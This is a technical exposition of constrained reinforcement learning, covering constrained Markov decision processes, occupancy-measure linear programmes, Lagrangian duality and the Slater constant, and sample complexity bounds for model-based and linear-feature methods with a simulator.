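# Constrained reinforcement learning with expected utility constraints: model-based methods and their guarantees

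## The constrained decision problem and how learning is measured

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over time, the agent tries to learn the way of acting with the largest expected total reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number at each step and a condition on its total.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai, 2024) gives the example of a wireless sensor that earns one unit of reward for each packet that reaches a server. Each transmission uses power, and average power must stay under a limit. The sensor can't transmit all the time without exceeding the limit, so it might transmit only when the channel is good or the queue of unsent packets is long.

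Researchers model such tasks as constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs), in which the environment emits a second signal alongside the reward. This signal goes by several names. In *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2020) call it utility and constrain its expected total. Utility in this sense differs from the utility function of decision theory, which ranks outcomes by how much someone wants them.

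### The problem

A finite CMDP has $S$ states and $A$ actions, and an episode lasts $H$ steps. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, it receives a reward $r_h(s,a)$ and a utility $u_h(s,a)$, both between 0 and 1. It then moves to state $s'$ with probability $p_h(s'\mid s,a)$. These transition probabilities depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier, which is what "Markov" means here. A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi_h(a\mid s)$ to each action in each state at each step. Its expected totals are

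$$V_r^\pi=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H r_h(s_h,a_h)\Big],\qquad V_u^\pi=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H u_h(s_h,a_h)\Big],$$

where the expectation runs over the chance in the environment and over the policy's own random choices. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_u^\pi\ge b .$$

A policy is feasible if it meets the threshold $b$. Problems with several utilities and several thresholds have the same form.

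Some papers replace fixed-length episodes with a process that runs forever, and multiply the reward and utility at time $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Totals then can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which takes the place of $H$. Others, including work by Aggarwal and colleagues, use the long-run average per step, so the present and the far future count equally.

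Many papers cap a total cost at a budget. For example, *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) uses a cost between 0 and 1 at each step and a budget $\alpha$ for the episode. Setting utility to one minus cost at each step turns "total cost at most $\alpha$" into "total utility at least $H-\alpha$", so $b=H-\alpha$. Any amount over the budget equals the shortfall in utility. In the discounted version, $b=1/(1-\gamma)-\alpha$. For the sensor, utility is the unused power.

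### A one-step example

Suppose a problem has one state and one step. A safe action has reward 0.2 and utility 1, a risky action has reward 1 and utility 0, and expected utility must be at least $b = 0.6$. There are only two deterministic policies. Taking the risky action yields the most reward but violates the constraint, while taking the safe action satisfies the constraint but yields a reward of only 0.2.

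Now let the agent take the risky action with probability $x$. Expected reward is $0.2+0.8x$ and expected utility is $1-x$. The threshold allows $x$ up to 0.4, and reward rises with $x$, so the best policy takes the risky action 40% of the time and earns 0.52. The best deterministic policy earns only 0.2, so randomizing raises the reward by a factor of 2.6.

The always-safe policy exceeds the threshold by 0.4, and no policy does better. This largest possible margin is the Slater constant,

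$$\zeta=\max_\pi V_u^\pi-b .$$

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) treats $\zeta$ as a measure of the size of the feasible set. If $\zeta$ is small, few policies are safe, and those few are safe only by a small margin.

### What the constraint does to dynamic programming

An agent that knows the transition probabilities of an unconstrained problem can solve it backwards. It finds the best action in every state at the last step, then the best action at the step before given what follows, and so on to the start. This works because the best continuation from a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there or on which other states it might have reached instead (Bellman's principle of optimality). The result is a single deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state.

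With a constraint, the principle can fail. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a two-state example. On the left, the agent can stay, for a reward of 0 and a utility of 0, or move right, for a reward of 1 and a utility of −1. On the right, it can only stay, for a reward of 1 and a utility of 1. Only the first step counts, expected utility must be at least 0, and the agent starts on the left with probability $\beta$. For $\beta$ above one half, the best policy stays on the left with probability $(2\beta-1)/\beta$. So an agent on the left should move right one time in three at $\beta=0.75$, and never at $\beta=1$. The best policy on the left depends on how likely the agent was to start on the right, because the positive utility from those starts offsets the negative utility of moving right.

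For discounted problems with $M$ constraints, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that some optimal stationary policy (one that uses the same rule at every time) randomises only slightly, using at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic policy. With one constraint, this policy randomises between two actions in at most one state.

An engineer might still prefer a deterministic policy, since random choices are hard to explain to the people they affect. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The proof uses a graph with $N$ vertices, where each vertex is a state and each outgoing edge is an action. The agent gets one unit whenever it leaves a chosen vertex. A deterministic policy collects a discounted total of exactly $1/(1-\gamma^N)$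 if and only if its path visits every vertex once before returning, and two opposite constraints can require the total to equal that value. A fast feasibility check would therefore be a fast way to detect such tours, which is a classic hard problem. Letting the agent randomise makes the constrained problem easier to compute and can also increase the reward.

### Occupancy measures and the linear programme

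It becomes easier after a change of variables. The occupancy measure of a policy lists how often the agent is in each state taking each action:

$$q_h(s,a)=\Pr(s_h=s,\;a_h=a).$$

Expected total reward is the sum of $q_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a)$ over all steps, states and actions, and expected total utility is the same sum with $u$ for $r$. Both are linear in $q$, although neither is linear in the policy. The numbers $q$ belong to some policy exactly when they are non-negative and the probability flowing into each state equals the probability flowing out. With $\mu(s)$ for the probability of starting in state $s$, the whole problem becomes a linear programme:

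$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{q\ge 0}\quad & \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,u_h(s,a)\ \ge\ b,\\
& \sum_a q_h(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}p_{h-1}(s\mid s',a')\,q_{h-1}(s',a')\quad\text{for } h\ge 2,\\
& \sum_a q_1(s,a)=\mu(s).
\end{aligned}$$

Efroni and colleagues credit this approach to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. The programme has $SAH$ unknowns, and any standard solver can solve it. The policy is then $\pi_h(a\mid s)=q_h(s,a)/\sum_{a'}q_h(s,a')$, with any choice allowed in states that the agent never reaches. In the one-step example, the programme has two unknowns that sum to 1, and the constraint requires the unknown for the safe action to be at least 0.6.

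Any weighted average of two occupancy measures also satisfies the flow conditions, so it is the occupancy measure of some policy. In other words, the set of occupancy measures is convex. One consequence concerns mixture policies, where the agent draws a policy at random from a list at the start of an episode and keeps to it until the end. A mixture's occupancy measure is the average over the list. So for any mixture there is a single policy, randomising step by step, with the same expected reward and the same expected utility. (Averaging the action probabilities themselves won't generally produce it. The averaging has to happen in $q$.)

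### The Lagrangian and the price of utility

A different approach removes the constraint and puts a price on utility. For a multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$, the Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda)=V_r^\pi+\lambda\,(V_u^\pi-b).$$

With $\lambda\ge 0$ fixed, maximising over policies is an ordinary decision problem with reward $r+\lambda u$, so backward induction works again. The maximum, $d(\lambda)$, is never below the best constrained reward, because a feasible policy has $V_u^\pi-b\ge 0$ and the term $\lambda(V_u^\pi-b)$ therefore never lowers its value. The dual problem is to choose the $\lambda$ that minimises this upper bound.

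In the one-step example, $d(\lambda)$ is the larger of $0.2+0.4\lambda$ (always safe) and $1-0.6\lambda$ (always risky). Its minimum is 0.52, at $\lambda=0.8$ where the two lines cross, and this equals the best constrained reward. This equality is called strong duality. It isn't obvious for general CMDPs, because the expected totals are not concave functions of the policy, and problems that lack concavity can have a gap between the two values.

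Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the duality gap is zero if rewards are bounded and some policy strictly exceeds the threshold (Slater's condition). Let $P(b)$ be the best reward attainable at threshold $b$. Take an optimal policy for each of two thresholds and form a weighted average of their occupancy measures. Because the set of occupancy measures is convex, some policy has this average as its occupancy measure. That policy meets the averaged threshold and earns the averaged reward, so $P$ at the averaged threshold is at least the average of its values at the two original thresholds. Thus $P$ is concave, and a standard theorem of convex analysis then implies that the duality gap is zero. In the one-step example, $P(b)=1-0.8b$, so each extra unit of required utility lowers the best attainable reward by 0.8,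 and this rate is $\lambda$.

Paternain and colleagues also showed that the duality gap stays small when a neural network represents the policy, provided the network can approximate any policy closely. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* had earlier found no gap for linear programmes with total costs, under suitable conditions. The absence of a gap depends on the environment having one fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) studies a case where those probabilities may lie anywhere in a range. The gap is then positive and vanishes when the range shrinks to a point.

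Knowing the right multiplier isn't enough to find the right policy. Strong duality appears to make constrained learning about as easy as the ordinary kind, and *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes what remains as a comparatively simple search for the multiplier. But at $\lambda=0.8$ the safe action is worth $0.2+0.8\times 1=1$ and the risky action is worth $1+0.8\times 0=1$, so a solver for ordinary problems could return either "always risky", which breaks the constraint, or "always safe", which earns less reward than the constraint allows. Both are optimal for the problem the solver was given. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this with rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy has the same expected winnings against an opponent who plays uniformly at random, but only uniform play can't be exploited.

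Primal-dual algorithms deal with the tie by averaging. They alternate between improving the policy at the current $\lambda$ and moving $\lambda$ against the surplus:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda-\eta\,(V_u^\pi-b),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size and the result stays within a fixed interval from 0 up to some cap. Suppose that, in the one-step example, the agent solves the priced problem exactly in each round. While $\lambda$ is below 0.8 it takes the risky action and $\lambda$ rises by $0.6\eta$. Above 0.8 it takes the safe action and $\lambda$ falls by $0.4\eta$. Rises and falls can balance only if the agent takes the risky action in 40% of rounds, so the mixture of all the rounds approaches the optimum. No single round's policy ever does. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, describe the same oscillation for the standard primal-dual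 method in general.

The cap on $\lambda$ has to come from somewhere, and the Slater constant supplies it. Let $\bar\pi$ be the policy with the largest margin, so that $V_u^{\bar\pi}=b+\zeta$, and let $\pi^*$ be the best feasible policy. At the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$, strong duality gives

$$V_r^{\pi^*}=d(\lambda^*)\ \ge\ \mathcal L(\bar\pi,\lambda^*)=V_r^{\bar\pi}+\lambda^*\zeta .$$

Rearranging,

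$$\lambda^*\le\frac{V_r^{\pi^*}-V_r^{\bar\pi}}{\zeta}\le\frac{H}{\zeta},$$

since total rewards lie between 0 and $H$. Ding and colleagues state the sharper first inequality, and Müller and colleagues use the second. The one-step example gives $0.32/0.4=0.8$ from the first, which is exact, and $1/0.4=2.5$ from the second.

A large multiplier causes difficulty for the algorithm and also makes the attainable reward sensitive to small estimation errors. If the safe action in the example instead has utility 0.61 and the risky one 0.59, with $b$ still 0.6, then $\zeta$ is 0.01, the best policy takes each action half the time, and $\lambda$ is 40. Misjudging the threshold by 0.005 then changes the attainable reward by 0.2. This sensitivity when few policies are safe is why $\zeta$ appears in so many of the guarantees for learning.

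### What an average constraint leaves open

Suppose an episode has ten steps and the threshold is 9. One policy delivers a total utility of 9 in every episode. Another delivers 10 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest. Both have an expected total of 9, so both are feasible, and the CMDP does not distinguish between them. The optimal policy in the one-step example is also of the second kind, since its utility is zero in 40% of episodes.

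Whether this matters depends on the quantity being constrained. For the sensor's power use, an average is close to what the engineer cares about, since energy saved today is available tomorrow. An average is a poor description of collisions, because a limit on the expected total does not rule out a rare disastrous episode. Müller and colleagues, for example, motivate their work with cars and drones that must not crash.

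A designer can recover some control by choosing a different signal. Suppose utility is 1 at the end of an episode if the running total reached 9, and 0 otherwise. Expected utility is then the probability that an episode's total reaches 9. This is 1 for the steady policy and 0.9 for the erratic one, so a threshold of 0.95 admits only the steady policy. But the state must now include the running total, which multiplies the number of states, and the learner has to gather data on each one.

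One could also constrain the run that actually happens instead of the average over possible runs. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) compares the two for long-running processes that can settle into separate groups of states. In these processes, constraints on expected frequencies can force a unique optimal policy that violates Bellman's principle, while constraints on the actual run avoid this problem. Most proven guarantees for learning in CMDPs still concern expectations, probably because the linear programme and strong duality both rely on them.

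### Learning without the transition probabilities

Everything above takes the transition probabilities as given, but a learning agent has only data. Aggarwal and colleagues distinguish model-based from model-free methods. A model-based method estimates the transition probabilities and plans with the estimate, for example by putting it into the linear programme. A model-free method learns a policy directly, or learns the value of each action in each state, without storing an estimate of the transitions. A model takes more memory, since a full table of transitions has $S^2AH$ entries and a table of action values has $SAH$. Researchers accept this mainly in the hope of learning more from each sample.

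The other distinction is how the agent gets its data. With a simulator, which theorists call a generative model, the agent can choose any state and action and receive a randomly sampled next state, without harming anyone if the action turns out badly. Vaswani and colleagues draw $N$ samples for each of the $SA$ state-action pairs and estimate each transition probability as the fraction of samples that landed in that next state. They assume that rewards and utilities are known, because these are easier to learn than the transition probabilities.

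Online, the agent picks a policy before each episode, runs it once, and sees only the states it happens to visit. To learn about a distant state it must find a way there, and each bad episode along the way has real consequences. Efroni and colleagues study this setting where the rewards and costs are also unknown.

### Measures for learning with a simulator

With a simulator, only the final policy counts. Sample complexity is the number of samples an algorithm needs in order to return, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy $\hat\pi$ whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best:

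$$V_r^{\hat\pi}\ge V_r^{\pi^*}-\varepsilon .$$

Vaswani and colleagues pair this with one of two conditions on utility. Relaxed feasibility requires $V_u^{\hat\pi}\ge b-\varepsilon$, which allows a shortfall of up to $\varepsilon$. Strict feasibility requires $V_u^{\hat\pi}\ge b$. In the one-step example with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the relaxed version accepts probabilities of the risky action from 0.275 to 0.5, and the strict version lowers the upper limit to 0.4.

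This difference changes what the learner has to do. When the constraint binds, the optimal policy's expected utility is exactly $b$, so even a small error in the estimated model can make the policy that is optimal for that model violate the true constraint. A learner that must satisfy the constraint therefore has to aim for an expected utility above $b$, and $\zeta$ is the largest margin it can aim for.

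Sample complexity bounds usually use $\tilde O$ notation, which omits constants and logarithmic factors. Under a bound of $\tilde O(SA/\varepsilon^2)$, for example, halving the permitted error $\varepsilon$ roughly quadruples the data required.

### Measures for learning online

Online, every episode counts. If the agent plays policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$, its regret after $K$ episodes is the reward it has given up against the best feasible policy:

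$$\mathrm{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^K\big(V_r^{\pi^*}-V_r^{\pi_k}\big).$$

There are two ways to add up the shortfalls in utility. With $[x]_+$ for the larger of $x$ and 0,

$$\text{summed violation}=\Big[\sum_{k=1}^K(b-V_u^{\pi_k})\Big]_+,\qquad
\text{positive-part violation}=\sum_{k=1}^K\big[b-V_u^{\pi_k}\big]_+ .$$

Ding and colleagues use summed violation, in which a surplus in one episode can offset a shortfall in another. Efroni and colleagues bound positive-part violation for some of their algorithms and summed violation for the rest. Müller and colleagues call positive-part violation strong. In the one-step example, following the always-risky policy for four episodes and the always-safe policy for six gives a summed violation of zero and a positive-part violation of 2.4.

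Regret in that run is also zero, because positive and negative terms cancel. Terms can be negative in constrained problems because an unsafe policy can have a higher expected reward than the best feasible one. Efroni and colleagues and Müller and colleagues therefore also study a regret that counts only the positive terms, which is 1.92 over the same ten episodes.

A useful bound grows more slowly than $K$, typically in proportion to $\sqrt K$, so the average loss per episode goes to zero. Such bounds also give guarantees for a final policy, the mixture of all $K$ policies. This mixture falls short of the best reward by $\mathrm{Regret}(K)/K$ and misses the threshold by the summed violation divided by $K$. If the regret and the summed violation are both at most $C\sqrt K$ for some constant $C$, then $(C/\varepsilon)^2$ episodes are enough for relaxed feasibility.

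Both violation measures compare the threshold with $V_u^{\pi_k}$, the policy's expected utility, and not with the utility the agent collected. The policy that yields 10 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise has an expected utility of 9, so at a threshold of 9 it adds nothing to either measure, even in the episodes where it yields 0. Aggarwal and colleagues add up the costs incurred along a single long run. Bad stretches count toward this total, though good stretches can still cancel them.

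## Upper bounds when any state can be simulated

When a simulator is available and there is no constraint, a simple method is to sample every state-action pair many times, estimate the transition probabilities, and solve the estimated model as though it were the real one. With a constraint, the estimated problem may have no feasible policy even though the real one does. This can happen if the safest policy's expected utility exceeds the threshold by only 0.01 and sampling error makes it look 0.02 lower.

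### Planning with the most favourable model

HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, got around this by planning over a set of models instead of a single one. Their algorithm draws $N$ next states for each of the $SA$ pairs and records the observed frequencies $\hat p(s'\mid s,a)$. It then admits every model $p'$ whose entries are all close to these frequencies, in the sense that

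$$|p'(s'\mid s,a)-\hat p(s'\mid s,a)|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{N}\log\frac{4}{\delta_p}}+\frac{2}{3N}\log\frac{4}{\delta_p},$$

where $\delta_p$ is the chance of error allowed for a single entry. (A simpler bound that ignores $\hat p$ takes over when it is smaller.) The true model lies in this set with high probability, so at least one model in the set has a feasible policy. The algorithm picks a policy and a model together, choosing the pair with the highest reward among those that meet the constraint. This is optimism, and it still amounts to a linear programme. If the unknowns count how often the agent goes from $s$ to $s'$ by taking $a$, the limits on $p'$ are linear in those counts.

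For episodes of $H$ steps and $M$ constraints, the method achieves relaxed feasibility with a total of

$$\frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}\,S^2A\,H^3\log\frac{12(M+2)SAH}{\delta}$$

samples. The number of constraints appears only inside the logarithm. With $S=100$, $A=10$, $H=10$ and $\delta=0.05$, going from one constraint to a hundred raises the total by about 22%. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues had in mind power grids and communication networks, which can have very many constraints, so this matters to them. The theorem does require a small $\varepsilon$, below $\tfrac29\sqrt{H/S}$. For the sizes just given that is 0.07, on totals that can reach 10.

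The upper bound on the number of samples grows with the square of the number of states, $S$. One factor of $S$ is the number of states to sample. The other comes from requiring the estimate to be accurate for every policy at once. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues show that no policy's estimated total is then off by more than about $\sqrt{SH^3/N}$. For a single policy fixed before sampling, the $S$ under the root would disappear. They required accuracy for every policy because the usual analysis uses Bellman's equation to follow only the optimal policy, and a constrained optimum need not satisfy such an equation.

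Vaswani and colleagues credit a 2021 paper by three of the same authors with the corresponding bound for discounted problems, $\tilde O(S^2A/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2))$. For unconstrained problems, the factor $S^2A$ is only $SA$, so it was unclear whether the constraint makes learning harder or the bound was loose.

### Solving the estimated problem one price at a time

Vaswani and colleagues removed the extra factor with an algorithm that needs no set of models. It runs as follows.

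1. Draw $N$ next states for each state-action pair and form $\hat p$. All the sampling happens here.
2. Add to each reward $r(s,a)$ its own random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and a small $\omega$.
3. Replace the threshold $b$ with a nearby value $b'$, and lay out a grid of multipliers $0,\varepsilon_1,2\varepsilon_1,\dots,U$.
4. Starting from $\lambda=0$, find the best policy in the estimated model when the reward is the perturbed reward plus $\lambda$ times the utility.
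5. Compute that policy's utility in the estimated model. Move $\lambda$ against the surplus over $b'$. Clip the result to the interval from 0 to $U$, round it to the nearest grid point, and go back to step 4.
6. After $T$ rounds, return the mixture of the $T$ policies.

Steps 4 and 5 are the primal-dual loop described earlier, run inside the estimated model. To see why the mixture is good, write $\hat V$ for totals in the estimated model, $\hat\pi_t$ for the policy of round $t$, and $\hat\pi^*$ for the best policy there that meets $b'$. Since $\hat\pi_t$ is the best policy at price $\lambda_t$, and $\hat\pi^*$ has a utility of at least $b'$,

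$$\hat V_r^{\hat\pi^*}-\hat V_r^{\hat\pi_t}\ \le\ \lambda_t\,(\hat V_u^{\hat\pi_t}-b').$$

Average this over the rounds and subtract $\lambda$ times the average surplus from both sides, for any fixed $\lambda$. With $\bar\pi$ for the mixture, the result is

$$\big(\hat V_r^{\hat\pi^*}-\hat V_r^{\bar\pi}\big)+\lambda\,\big(b'-\hat V_u^{\bar\pi}\big)\ \le\ \frac1T\sum_{t}(\lambda_t-\lambda)(\hat V_u^{\hat\pi_t}-b').$$

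The right-hand side compares the changing multiplier with a constant $\lambda$. A standard argument for gradient descent bounds it by roughly $U/((1-\gamma)\sqrt T)$, plus about $\varepsilon_1\sqrt T/(1-\gamma)$ from rounding. Setting $\lambda=0$ bounds the reward that the mixture gives up, and setting $\lambda=U$ bounds its violation, provided $U$ is larger than the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$. This condition is needed because each unit of violation can raise the reward by at most $\lambda^*$, so a penalty of $U$ per unit leaves a net penalty of at least $U-\lambda^*$. For a fixed $U$, about $1/\varepsilon_{\rm opt}^2$ rounds and a grid spacing of about $\varepsilon_{\rm opt}^2$ bring both errors below $\varepsilon_{\rm opt}$.

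A linear programming solver could find the optimum of the estimated problem directly, but for an arbitrary solver Vaswani and colleagues have only the older rate with $S^2$. Their proof of the better rate needs the loop because the loop can produce only a limited set of policies.

### What the perturbation and the rounding do

If a policy is fixed before sampling, so that it doesn't depend on the samples, then $N$ samples per pair give an estimate of its total with an error of about $1/\sqrt{(1-\gamma)^3N}$. The exponent is 3 because the variances along a trajectory add up to the variance of the discounted total, which is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. Spreading this over the roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps that count and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the stated error. Bounding each step separately would give an exponent of 4. Values run up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so sampling noise in one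 transition can shift the estimate by about $1/((1-\gamma)\sqrt N)$, and adding that up over the steps gives $1/((1-\gamma)^2\sqrt N)$. This bound is looser because it assumes the largest possible noise at every step, which the limit on total variance rules out.

The planner uses the samples to choose the policies in the loop, so it tends to favour policies that look better in the samples than they are. One remedy is to require accurate estimates for all $A^S$ deterministic policies. The number of samples needed then grows with the logarithm of the number of policies, $S\log A$, which brings back the unwanted factor of $S$.

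Vaswani and colleagues instead adapt a proof technique for unconstrained problems. For a given pair $(s,a)$, they alter the estimated model so that action $a$ leads from $s$ straight back to $s$, with some reward $v$. The best policy in the altered model doesn't depend on the samples drawn for $(s,a)$, and for one particular $v$ it is also the best policy in the unaltered model. That $v$ depends on the data, so the proof covers a finite list of candidates spaced closely enough that one lies near it. This works only if a small error in $v$ leaves the best policy unchanged, which requires the best action in each state to beat the second best by some minimum gap.

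The perturbation in step 2 creates the gap. Two actions can tie exactly under the original rewards, but adding random amounts to the rewards prevents exact ties with probability one and makes near ties rare. For a single reward function, the gap is at least $\omega\delta(1-\gamma)/(3SA^2)$ with probability $1-\delta$. This bound can be tiny, but the gap only determines the length of the list of candidates, and the sample size depends logarithmically on that length. The perturbation also changes every policy's total reward by up to $\omega/(1-\gamma)$, so $\omega$ has to be small.

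Rounding is needed because the argument so far covers a single reward function, while each $\lambda$ defines a different one and there are infinitely many values of $\lambda$ between 0 and $U$. The grid reduces these to about $U/\varepsilon_1$ values. The proof applies the argument to each of them, which again adds a logarithmic factor to the bound.

When the optimum of the estimated problem has to randomise, two deterministic policies tie at $\lambda^*$, so there is no gap there. In that case, a gap at every grid point implies that $\lambda^*$ is not on the grid.

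With these two devices, the value estimates for the loop's policies are as accurate as those for a policy fixed in advance, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee applies only to the mixture, and some of the individual policies in it will usually violate the constraint. Replacing the mixture with an equivalent single policy would require the true occupancy measures, but the learner has only estimates of them.

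### Loosening and tightening the threshold

For relaxed feasibility, the algorithm plans with $b'=b-\tfrac38\varepsilon$. This looser threshold keeps $\pi^*$, the best feasible policy in the real environment, feasible in the estimated model as long as the estimate of its utility is off by at most $\tfrac38\varepsilon$, so the planner's result can be compared with $\pi^*$. The mixture may fall short of the true threshold by up to $\tfrac38\varepsilon$ from the loosening, $\tfrac14\varepsilon$ from stopping the loop early and $\tfrac38\varepsilon$ from estimation error, for a total of $\varepsilon$. The loss in reward is also at most $\varepsilon$, with up to $\tfrac14\varepsilon$ each from the perturbation, the loop, the estimate for $\pi^*$ and the estimate for the mixture.

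All the estimates therefore need an accuracy proportional to $\varepsilon$. Setting $1/\sqrt{(1-\gamma)^3N}\approx\varepsilon$ and multiplying $N$ by the number of pairs gives

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

This is the same rate as for unconstrained problems. The Slater constant $\zeta$ doesn't appear in it, although $\zeta$ determines how large the optimal multiplier can be. Loosening the threshold gives the estimated problem a margin proportional to $\varepsilon$, so the multiplier is at most of order $1/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$ even when the original problem has almost no margin. This bound affects the number of rounds, but the sample size depends on it only logarithmically.

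For strict feasibility, the algorithm shifts the constraint in the opposite direction. It plans with $b'=b+\Delta$ and requires the loop's error plus the estimation error to stay within $\Delta$, so the true utility of the mixture is at least $b$. $\Delta$ cannot be too large, because tightening the constraint lowers the reward at a rate set by the multiplier. The loss is $0.8\Delta$ in the one-step example and $40\Delta$ in the version with a small margin.

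In general, $\pi^*$ may look as though its utility is only $b-\Delta$ in the estimated model, while the planner has to reach $b+\Delta$. The cost is therefore up to $2\Delta\lambda^*$. Vaswani and colleagues bound $\lambda^*$ by about $2/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$, and the cost stays below a fraction of $\varepsilon$ if

$$\Delta\ \propto\ \varepsilon\,(1-\gamma)\,\zeta .$$

(Their theorem sets the constant at one twentieth and their proof at one fortieth, which makes no difference to the rate.) The learner now has to estimate utility to within $\Delta$ instead of $\varepsilon$. Putting $\Delta$ where $\varepsilon$ stood gives

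$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\Delta^2}\right)=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\right),$$

and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, up to logarithms. Even the strict guarantee holds only with high probability, so an unlucky draw of samples can still produce an infeasible policy.

### The rates in numbers

With $S=100$, $A=10$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=1$, totals run from 0 to 10 and the permitted error is a tenth of that range. We omit constants and logarithms except in the threshold shift. The rates of Vaswani and colleagues then give the following.

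| | Relaxed, any $\zeta$ | Strict, $\zeta=1$ | Strict, $\zeta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the threshold | −0.375 | +0.0025 | +0.00025 |
| Samples | $10^6$ | $10^8$ | $10^{10}$ |
| Rounds of the loop | $10^4$ | $10^6$ | $10^{10}$ |

Reducing $\zeta$ from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the number of samples needed for strict feasibility by 100. The number of rounds grows by a factor of 10,000 because it scales as $1/\zeta^4$. Additional rounds require only computing time, not samples, but each one involves solving a full decision problem.

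Part of the fifth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the units in which $\varepsilon$ and $\zeta$ are measured. If they are written as fractions $e$ and $z$ of the largest possible total, $1/(1-\gamma)$, the bounds become $SA/((1-\gamma)e^2)$ for relaxed feasibility and $SA/((1-\gamma)e^2z^2)$ for strict. For fixed $e$ and $z$, the data required in both cases grows only in proportion to the effective horizon, and strict feasibility requires $1/z^2$ times as much data as relaxed. In the table $z$ is 0.1 or 0.01, which accounts for the factors of 100 and 10,000 between the two.

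These figures should not be read as sample budgets. With the proof's constants included, the relaxed case at 95% confidence requires about $3\times10^{11}$ samples where the leading term is $10^6$. Nearly all of the difference comes from crude constants and from the logarithm that accounts for the perturbation and the grid. The guarantee of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues has a much smaller constant, so the newer one needs fewer samples only when there are more than roughly a hundred states. This comparison is loose, since one theorem is for episodes and the other for discounted totals. In practice the algorithm may well need far less data than its proof requires. The theorems are more useful for showing how the data requirement scales, for example that it grows a hundredfold when the margin shrinks tenfold.

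The strict version also takes $\zeta$ as an input, which a learner wouldn't normally know. Vaswani and colleagues show that the learner can estimate $\zeta$ to within a factor of 2 using a further $\tilde O(SA/((1-\gamma)^3\zeta^2))$ samples. At $\zeta=0.1$ the leading term is $10^8$, or 1% of the main sample bound.

### Too many states to sample each one

A learner can't sample every state-action pair when there are billions of states. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) instead assumes that a known function $\phi$ describes each pair by $d$ numbers, called features, and that the reward, the utility and the probability of each next state are all linear in these features. The learner can then use samples from one pair to learn about others.

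Their algorithm first selects about $d$ state-action pairs whose features together represent those of all the other pairs well, which is a classical problem in the design of experiments. It samples only those pairs and stores the results. The loop over $\lambda$ is similar to the earlier one but doesn't use the perturbation or the grid. In each round, one routine uses the stored samples to find a good policy for the reward $r+\lambda u$, and another estimates the policy's utility.

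The analysis separates the constraint from the learning. If both routines are accurate to within $f$, then planning with $b'=b-2f$ gives up at most $4f$ in reward and misses the threshold by at most $6f$. Planning with $b'=b+4f$ meets the threshold exactly and gives up at most $16f/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$, provided $f\le\zeta/6$. So strict feasibility inflates the error by about $1/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$ whichever routines one plugs in, and the sample size by the square of that. With the routines that Liu and colleagues chose, the totals are

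$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\right).$$

With $d=20$ and the other numbers as in the table, the leading term is $4\times10^6$ for the relaxed rate and $4\times10^8$ for the strict rate with $\zeta=1$, regardless of the number of states. The relaxed rate is within a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ of what even unconstrained linear problems require. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the strict rate is also loose only in its dependence on $1/(1-\gamma)$.

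They call their method model-free because it never represents transition probabilities explicitly, but it stores every sampled transition and reuses them all at each $\lambda$, so it has much in common with a model-based method. The linearity assumption is the stronger restriction. A designer has to supply features in which the dynamics, reward and utility are at least approximately linear, and the guarantee doesn't show how to find them.

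### Long-run averages

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) extends the relaxed and strict results to long-run averages per step. With no discount factor to limit how long the effects of a sampling error can last, it uses two other quantities. The transient time $B$ bounds the expected number of steps before an agent following any deterministic policy enters the set of states it will keep revisiting. The bias span $W$ bounds how much the choice of starting state can add to the total reward or utility, beyond the long-run average.

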